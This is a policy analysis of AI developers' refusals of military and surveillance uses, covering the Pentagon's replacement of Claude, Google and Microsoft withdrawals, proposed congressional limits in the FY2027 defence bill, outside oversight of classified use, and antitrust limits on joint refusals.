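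Installing the new models took much longer than signing the agreements. On 20 March, a colonel confirmed that the Marine Corps would not use Claude in the Maven Smart System (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). But in June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems. A Korean news report, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), relays a BBC story of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. That was more than a month after its original target and about seven months after the President's order.

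### Whether the replacements are as good

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on American television on 11 October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that he listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and openly released models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Sankar had a commercial interest in making this claim, since he also said that the ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth.

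No public test appears to compare Claude with its replacements on military work. Michael's report that Maven's users prefer ChatGPT is a little unfair to Anthropic, because Vincent quotes him as referring to "newer versions" of ChatGPT. The Pentagon had presumably stopped installing new versions of Claude after deciding to remove it, so users were probably comparing a recent model with an old one.

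Even if the replacements are equally capable on average, they could cause trouble for a while. Scientific American points out that each model fails in its own way. An analyst who has learned over several months where Claude tends to go wrong has to start again with ChatGPT, and may miss errors in the meantime. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that having several models at once is an advantage because users who can compare answers will learn faster that the systems differ.

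The government doesn't need an equally good model to get around a developer's refusal, though. Where AI saves a lot of labour, a model well behind the best one may still be adequate. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. If he is right, and a worse model would take eight hours, a commander would notice the difference but would be unlikely to go back to 50 planners.

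### Open-weight models

If every developer of closed models refused, a government could still run open-weight models, which no developer can take back. Michael called open models a new effort for the department.

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that this makes open models the natural choice for a state that wants control, because the state keeps the capability whatever happens to the vendor's policies or finances. Robert Dees, a retired American general, wants the government to invest in its own open models for a similar reason. In *A retired general’s warning* (2026), he complains that private companies have "effective veto power" over military uses of AI. He seems to overstate this, because the Pentagon already had a copy of Claude that Anthropic couldn't switch off. An open model would still free the government from bargaining over terms or waiting for the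 developer to provide updates.

An open model limits how much a government can lose when closed developers refuse. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the best closed model is worth 100 to a government and an open model it has already installed is worth 70. If every closed developer refused at once, the government would lose 30. If the open model did the disputed task perfectly well, the government would lose nothing.

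How far open models trail closed ones depends on the task. Grogan wrote in March that open models had matched commercial ones for most purposes, but in the British and American tests in July, Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed models at breaking into computer systems. Sorting purchased location records is probably much easier, so a refusal by closed developers might slow an advanced cyber operation but do very little to prevent domestic surveillance, one of the two uses Anthropic was most concerned about.

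### Project Maven and the drone-swarm contest

Google let its Project Maven contract lapse after employees protested in 2018, and Palantir took over the work. Google's departure may have delayed the project but did not end it. Google's contract was worth a few million dollars, according to The Next Web, and Maven has since become a $13 billion programme, according to Tom's Hardware.

Google's exit led it to adopt public principles in 2018 that ruled out weapons and surveillance technology. It removed that passage in February 2025, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", and is now one of the companies supplying models in Claude's place. Its refusal kept it out of some military work for several years, while its competitors gained experience and contracts in that field.

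In 2026 Google made a narrower withdrawal, from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build software that turns a commander's spoken words, such as "left", into instructions for a swarm of autonomous drones. Google had advanced in the contest, but on 11 February it told the government it was dropping out. It officially cited a lack of resources, but records that Bloomberg reviewed showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review. The news came out in late April, just as Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

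The Next Web doubts that the distinction matters much, because the Pentagon can use a general model on a closed network for the same tasks the contest covered. This is a fair criticism, but turning a general model into reliable drone software takes a lot of skilled engineering, which Google did withhold. However, a contest is designed to have several entrants, and the other entrants' engineers can do that work instead.

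Google's exit also couldn't influence anyone else, because the company gave a different reason in public. A rival that heard only about a shortage of resources would have had no reason to take the exit as a warning and would have seen it as an opportunity.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft had much more technical power over its customer than Google or Anthropic had over theirs. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store intercepted phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. According to Datamation's *Microsoft Blocks Israeli Military Access to AI and Cloud*, the system took in millions of calls a day and kept them in Dutch data centres. The military intercepted the calls itself and used AI to analyse the stored recordings,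 according to eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry’s Azure Access After Surveillance Report*.

A few months earlier, Microsoft had said it had no evidence of misuse. After the Guardian's report, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the review had found evidence for parts of the report and that Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services, according to Capacity's *Microsoft cuts cloud and AI services to Israeli military unit* (2025). Microsoft was enforcing its terms of service, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, and could do so because the services ran on its own machines.

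But Unit 8200 had already moved the data within days of the August article and planned to use Amazon Web Services instead, according to Datamation. There seems to be no public evidence that settles whether the recordings ever reached Amazon. An unnamed Israeli official said that Microsoft's decision did "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the army, according to Breached.company, a cybersecurity site. An official would probably say so even if it were untrue, but the claim is consistent with the early move.

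The unit had seven weeks between the article and the cutoff. Microsoft could have acted sooner, but only by cutting off a military customer based on a newspaper report. A careful investigation gives the customer time to leave, at least when the accusation is already public.

The withdrawal was also narrow. Microsoft wouldn't tell the Associated Press how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to any of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, according to Value the Markets' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*. Hossam Nasr, one of the employees who lost their jobs or faced arrest after protesting, called the decision an unprecedented win but said it covered only "a small subset of services" for one unit. Human Rights Watch and other rights groups asked Microsoft to suspend any other business that contributed to abuses by the Israeli military (*Microsoft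 should avoid contributing to rights abuses*, 2025).

Other governments may draw a different lesson from the episode and make themselves harder to cut off. The Israel Democracy Institute warned that a country can keep its servers at home while "the kill switch sits abroad". A successful withdrawal gives every security agency that hears of it a reason to keep a spare supplier or run its own systems, which makes the next withdrawal less effective.

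### What made the difference

| | Google, Project Maven | Google, drone swarm | Microsoft, Unit 8200 | Anthropic, Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's power to stop its part | Could decline new work | Could stop developing | Could disable the service | Could not switch off the model |
| How the disputed use came to light | Employees knew the project | The contest stated its purpose | Journalists investigated | The Pentagon demanded wider terms |
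| Customer's alternatives | Palantir | Other entrants | Another cloud company | No classified substitute at first, several later |
| Company's own government? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Result | Work continued and grew | Google left; the Pentagon got Gemini under another deal | Company's part ended; the unit had moved its data | Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months and penalised the company |

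Four cases are too few to separate these causes properly, especially because companies are more likely to leave when they have little to lose by it. But the cases suggest that the customer's alternatives matter most. Microsoft had the technical power that Anthropic lacked, and good evidence of misuse, but Unit 8200 could store its recordings elsewhere because cloud storage is easy to replace. If the unit had relied on a model that only Microsoft could supply, the same cutoff might have forced it to choose between the surveillance and everything else it did with the model.

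A supplier's technical control over its service still determines how quickly a withdrawal takes effect and how selective it can be. Microsoft disabled particular services and kept the rest of its business with the Israeli military. Anthropic could not do this, and the Pentagon kept using Claude during the war with Iran after their dispute.

Technical control is also of little use without evidence of how a customer is using the system. Microsoft controlled the servers the whole time they held the recordings, but began its review only after journalists had described what was stored there. On a classified American network, a developer would not control the servers, and in most cases it would have no press reports to alert it.

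Refusing a foreign government usually harms a developer less than refusing its own, even when the developer has the same objection to both. Israel could switch to another supplier, but it couldn't exclude Microsoft from the American market. The Pentagon could make other customers nervous about Anthropic, and the D.C. Circuit has let part of the Pentagon's exclusion of the company stand.

### Leaving or staying

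The simplest argument for leaving is that a company is responsible for what it does, even if another company would do it instead. The Google employees who opposed the classified agreement argued that rejecting all such work was "the only way to guarantee" that the company would not be associated with the harms they feared. This argument doesn't depend on the refusal changing the government's conduct. It is also a reply to the common excuse that other suppliers would take part anyway. If every supplier reasons this way, their willingness makes each refusal look pointless.

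Leaving can also influence other companies. Amnesty International (2025) said that Microsoft's decision sent them "a strong signal". Anthropic's refusal, which put domestic surveillance on the front pages, may have had a similar effect. OpenAI strengthened its surveillance terms three days after signing its deal, and it might have felt less pressure to do so if Anthropic had quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms. But the apparent effect didn't last long, since Google's reported terms in April were looser.

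People who favour staying reply that a company that leaves has nobody present when officials decide how to use models. Anthropic maintained its two restrictions for about two years as a supplier, but they stopped applying on the Pentagon's networks when it was replaced. A supplier can warn officials that a model is bad at some task, help them build safeguards, and argue against a particular use before it becomes routine. If the companies with the strongest objections all leave, officials will hear only from companies that object less.

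If a company keeps supplying the government, its influence depends on how much it can still see of how its models are used and what it could still refuse. If OpenAI does run its own safety layer, it would keep much of its ability to do both. Google reportedly agreed to adjust its filters on request, so it would rely mostly on officials' willingness to listen.

Staying can also help officials defend a use the company opposes. If a supplier has published principles against mass surveillance, officials can cite them to reassure the public, even if the contract doesn't make them enforceable. The public may then worry less than it would about a supplier with no such principles. A company that stays could reduce this risk by saying in advance what would make it leave and publishing the contract terms that would let it.

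## Changing who sets the limits: legislation, outside oversight and joint positions

The government can usually replace a developer that refuses on its own. A law would apply no matter which supplier the government used, and a common position among developers might leave the government without a replacement. Either would change who sets the limits on the government's use of AI, and people disagree about who should set them.

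### Who should decide

The Pentagon argues that elected officials should set the limits. Voters can punish a president's party, and Congress can question the defence secretary under oath, but the public has no comparable power over Dario Amodei. Officials also know more than any vendor about the threats a country faces. But the officials who want to use a model would then set the limits on their own use, and voters can't punish them for uses that stay secret.

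Officials can also change their own limits quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that no statute governs these weapons, so the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has become national policy in practice. In March 2026 Human Rights Watch warned in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* that Pete Hegseth's January memorandum had apparently removed the directive's requirement of human judgement over the use of force. The warning was probably premature, because in June the President was still ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. But an order like that is enough to reopen the policy.

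The argument for letting developers set limits is that they know how their models fail and may be the only outside check where the law lags. But a company answers to its owners and can drop a principle when it becomes expensive. Google's 2018 promise not to build weapons or surveillance technology lasted about seven years. Technical knowledge also justifies some limits better than others. Anthropic is well placed to say that Claude would pick the wrong targets, but it has no special expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should tolerate.

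Congress has the clearest authority because it can bind both the Pentagon and its suppliers. It also debates most of its rules in public, but it is slow and often defers to the executive on security. Members of both parties tried in 2023 to ban AI from launching nuclear weapons, and a Senate committee proposed the ban again three years later. Congress may now be less deferential than usual. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreement between lawmakers and the Pentagon.

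Few people in this dispute deny that Congress could settle it. The disagreement is mostly about what should happen until it does. People who think the government may do whatever the law doesn't prohibit will side with the Pentagon. Others think Congress never considered cheap mass surveillance, and so never permitted it. They will want a temporary check and may accept one from a company.

### The bills before Congress

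Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six Senate bills on military AI. Nearly all require some form of human control over the use of force, but none fully defines that control. The bills differ mainly in their exceptions and in which systems they cover.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill is the simplest. It would ban the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, for domestic mass surveillance, or in lethal autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to her office's summary, *AI Guardrails Act* (Office of Senator Slotkin, 2026). The last two bans closely match Anthropic's two restrictions.

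However, the defence secretary could waive the weapons ban in extraordinary circumstances if a system made errors no more often than a human operator. An early version of Maven would have failed this test. It identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and only 30% of the time in snow. A better system could pass and still do more harm, because the test compares error rates, not the total number of errors. At an error rate of 4%, people who choose 100 targets a day make four mistakes, while a system that chooses 1,000 a day makes 40.

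Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) covers more systems, including semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to "prioritize, recommend, or engage targets". The act could apply to software like Maven if that software counts as part of a weapon system. The military mostly uses frontier models for this kind of advisory work, which a law limited to weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves would not cover.

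The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, is more favorable to the Pentagon. It would establish an official policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities" under rigorous human oversight. It would exempt some weapons that the secretary considers "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives, if people supervise them continuously and Congress does not object.

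The Coons-Reed bill became the main basis for the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, which the committee finished on 10 June. Congress passes a defence authorization act every year, so a provision in it is much more likely to become law than a separate bill. According to Liang, the Republican majority accepted the AI provisions into the base text, which also included substantial parts of Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

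Under the committee's draft, commanders and operators must understand the situation in which a system is operating and be able to supervise it, intervene and stop it. Systems must keep records of how they selected targets and let people take manual control. The Pentagon must sort systems into two tiers by how much human judgement they require.

The draft includes versions of Slotkin's three bans but not her waiver. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the surveillance ban covers using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Liang found this ban less specific than the protections in other Democratic senators' bills.

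The draft gives operators the power to stop a strike but doesn't ensure that they have time to judge one. American forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Ten officers dividing those targets and working without a break would have had about 14 minutes for each, hardly enough to check the intelligence behind it. The committee also wanted the Pentagon to move faster. Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) reports that the same bill directs the department to prepare to use AI agents "at scale and speed".

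The House committee's bill was less detailed and left more to the Pentagon. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that the House bill did not strengthen the requirements for human control.

| | Senate committee's bill | House committee's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Operators must be able to supervise, intervene in and stop a system | The Pentagon must update its own directive to address human responsibility and intervention |
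| Banned uses | Nuclear launch, some domestic surveillance, and lethal force without appropriate human judgement | No equivalent bans |
| Testing | Realistic tests under the Pentagon's operational test office | The updated directive must address testing |
| Failures | A repository of incidents | A reporting programme, protection for people who report, and annual reports to Congress |

Don Beyer and three other House members wanted more, and in July they introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would make the military's use of AI-enabled systems subject to human command responsibility. In late October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put robust limits in the defence bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026).

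On 8 December, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), based on the Senate committee's bill and the one the House passed on 22 July. The Act's research title keeps two of the House committee's AI items: a pilot programme on data security for AI systems, and autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels. It no longer lists a pilot programme on proving that a human authorised a consequential action. None of the items listed in that title bans the use of frontier models for surveillance or targeting.

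The provisions that matter most to this dispute include the Senate's three bans and the House's reporting programme. They came from later titles of the two bills, so the research title doesn't show whether they are in the negotiated bill. They are best treated as proposals until they appear in a signed law. Both chambers still have to pass the negotiated bill, and the President has to sign it.

If the Senate's bans became law as the committee wrote them, they would bind the Pentagon, presumably including the National Security Agency unless the final wording exempted it. They would not bind the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security, which do much more of the government's domestic investigation. Addressing Anthropic's concern about mass surveillance would therefore require a broader law than the defence bill.

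### What a statute adds to a contract

The Pentagon escaped Anthropic's restrictions by replacing Claude, but a statute would apply whether the department used ChatGPT, an open-weight model or a system it had built itself. A developer that refused the banned use would also no longer lose business to a less scrupulous rival.

A new statute would also change what existing contracts allow. Google's reported agreement allows "any lawful government purpose". If Congress banned the Pentagon from using AI to profile people in the United States, profiling protesters near a military base would no longer be a lawful purpose, and Google wouldn't have to renegotiate. OpenAI says its contract fixes the surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today". Read literally, that wording might also keep a later, stricter law out of the contract. The law would still bind the Pentagon directly, but OpenAI might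 find it harder to claim a breach of contract.

A statute would also make it safer for a developer to refuse, because officials would find it harder to call a company a supply chain risk for declining to help them break the law than for enforcing its own policy.

The effect of such a law would still depend on its wording. The Senate committee took the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from Directive 3000.09, where it has long lacked a clear definition. Putting the phrase into law would stop a defence secretary from deleting it, but the department's lawyers would still be the first to judge what is appropriate. The committee's other requirements, such as a way to stop the system, are more concrete and easier to check.

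Courts might rarely get the chance to correct those lawyers. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was intercepting their communications or was certain to do so. People whose records a classified model had searched would face the same problem. Congress can cut funding or call officials to testify, but it also needs to know what happened.

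Developers take a risk if they ask Congress to decide. If Congress bans a few uses and tells the Pentagon to maximise the rest, officials can say that the public's representatives have considered the question. A company could still refuse to sell for a use that Congress allowed, but it could no longer argue that it was filling a gap in the law.

### Whether outside overseers can see classified use

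The Pentagon's inspector general comes closest to having the necessary access. The office has investigators with security clearances and can demand the department's records. But federal law lets the defence secretary block an investigation that would need sensitive operational plans or intelligence. The inspector general must then report the block to Congress. The office is also exposed to political pressure. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

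Congressional committees can receive classified briefings, but they depend heavily on what the department tells them. The House committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give them more information. Section 1502 would require prompt internal reporting of AI incidents, such as a system operating outside its approved limits or failing to disengage when ordered. Congress would get annual reports from 2027 to 2031, with a classified annex if needed.

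Under this programme, contractors and subcontractors at any tier could report an incident in good faith, and the department could not punish them for the report alone. An OpenAI engineer with a security clearance who saw a model malfunction would therefore have a protected way to report it, though the report would go to a Pentagon official and not to OpenAI's executives.

The programme is much better at catching failures than deliberate misuse. If officials approved a surveillance project and the model worked as they intended, there might be no incident to report. Congress also receives detailed accounts only of incidents that kill or injure American service members, so an AI error that killed civilians abroad could appear only as part of a total in a table.

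The Pentagon's operational test office could find some faults before a system reaches the field. The Senate committee's bill would require it to check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. However, according to Liang, the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, so the office might have to take on this large new job with much less money.

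Some developers have also let outside evaluators into their offices. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. OpenAI followed in November, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes its agreements with four organisations. Evaluators with this access may be able to check how a company trains a model, which could help address the appeals judges' worry that Anthropic might hide unwanted behaviour in a new version.

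But an evaluator inside Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, because Anthropic can't see them either. The auditors that companies promised to hire under the White House Accord have the same problem. An evaluator at OpenAI might see more, since OpenAI says it runs its own safety layer for classified work. That evaluator would still need a clearance and presumably the Pentagon's consent. To detect forbidden uses reliably, an outside body would need the Pentagon's logs and a right to report to someone the Pentagon doesn't control.

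For now the public often learns about military use by accident. In a sworn declaration submitted in a lawsuit against xAI in June 2026, the Pentagon's AI chief stated, according to Just Security, that a government version of Grok had contributed to Maven workflows behind strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. The lawsuit was not designed to oversee military AI, and most classified uses will never come up in a lawsuit.

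### Employees and trade associations

Developers' employees sometimes know what their company is building before anyone outside does, and a company can't easily replace its best researchers. Google gave up Project Maven after its employees' letter in 2018, but signed its classified agreement in 2026 despite a second letter. The second letter had about a fifth as many signatures, which may partly explain the different outcome, but Google also had much more to gain in 2026, and its rivals had already signed agreements.

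Employees don't commit their company to anything by signing a letter or filing a brief. OpenAI and Google staff filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit while their employers were supplying models to replace Claude. Judges can learn from such a brief how people in the industry understand the risks, but it can't stop a company from selling its models.

Trade associations told the courts how the government's measures damaged contractors. Their members mainly want assurance that the government won't punish them over a commercial disagreement. They share a position on a supplier's right to refuse, which is much easier to reach than agreement on what to refuse. A company that sells surveillance software could support Anthropic in court and still compete for its contracts.

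### Common terms and antitrust law

If OpenAI, Google and SpaceX agreed with Anthropic not to supply models for mass domestic surveillance, the Pentagon could no longer get around the limit by switching to another closed frontier model. It would also find it much harder to exclude the companies that refused, because it would lose nearly every source of the best models. It could still use open-weight models.

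However, a joint position by the companies could violate antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement not to sell to a customer except on certain terms can be a group boycott. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington, D.C. had jointly refused new court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held this illegal, even though the customer was a government and the lawyers said better pay would improve the defence of poor clients.

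AI developers could answer that they would be giving up revenue, whereas the lawyers stood to profit. That profit was part of the reason the Court did not give the lawyers the protection it had given a civil rights boycott of white merchants in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982). But the civil rights boycotters were mostly customers, while the developers are competing sellers. A safety justification might not protect the developers either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings, and the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. How these cases would apply to a joint refusal over surveillance is unsettled, and a cautious company lawyer would probably advise against being the test case.

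The Justice Department enforces the Sherman Act, so the administration that wanted the model would also decide whether to prosecute the companies that withheld it. Companies can ask the department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but they would be asking the executive branch to approve a joint refusal to supply the government.

Developers have safer options. Each can independently adopt and publish the same limit, as long as they haven't agreed to do so. Sam Altman could legally say that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines. The companies can also develop common reliability tests, which courts usually judge by weighing the benefits against any harm to competition. If a shared test showed that every model chose wrong targets too often, each company would have the same reason to refuse, but would have to decide separately. But any company acting separately can change its mind when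 the Pentagon offers a contract.

Competitors can also lobby together. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court has generally protected joint efforts to persuade the government to pass or enforce laws, even when the companies hope to benefit. AI developers could therefore jointly ask Congress to ban a use of their models, even if they might not be allowed to agree among themselves to refuse it.

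### Lobbying and private vetoes

Critics of corporate power may see lobbying for legal limits as little better than a company setting the limits itself. AI companies have money, expertise and access that most citizens lack, and their lobbyists are unelected. A company might also ask for rules that suit its products or that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. If a developer shouldn't decide how the military uses AI, it isn't clear that it should help write the law on the subject.

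Congress can reject a limit that a developer proposes. When a developer argues for one before a committee, the Pentagon and rival companies can respond, and members who vote for it have to defend their votes. A contract term needs only the agreement of the developer and the government, and either can refuse on its own. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) is an example of open argument that opponents could read and answer, although it comes from an advocacy group and not a developer. The group asked both armed services committees to keep final decisions about lethal autonomous weapons with human service members, and cited Vice President J.D. Vance's own calls to leave life-and-death decisions to people.

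But this reply applies only to lobbying done in public. Calls from technology leaders reportedly helped weaken the June order on frontier models, and the public had no chance to answer them. Anthropic's refusal was more open than much ordinary lobbying, because Amodei published his reasons and the Pentagon could dispute them.

That publicity may also have influenced Congress. Four months after Anthropic failed to get the Pentagon to accept its two restrictions, a Senate committee with a Republican majority approved bans on much the same uses. Bloomberg Law links these proposed bans to the Anthropic dispute, and Liang attributes the wave of bills to growing unease about the administration's changes to AI policy.
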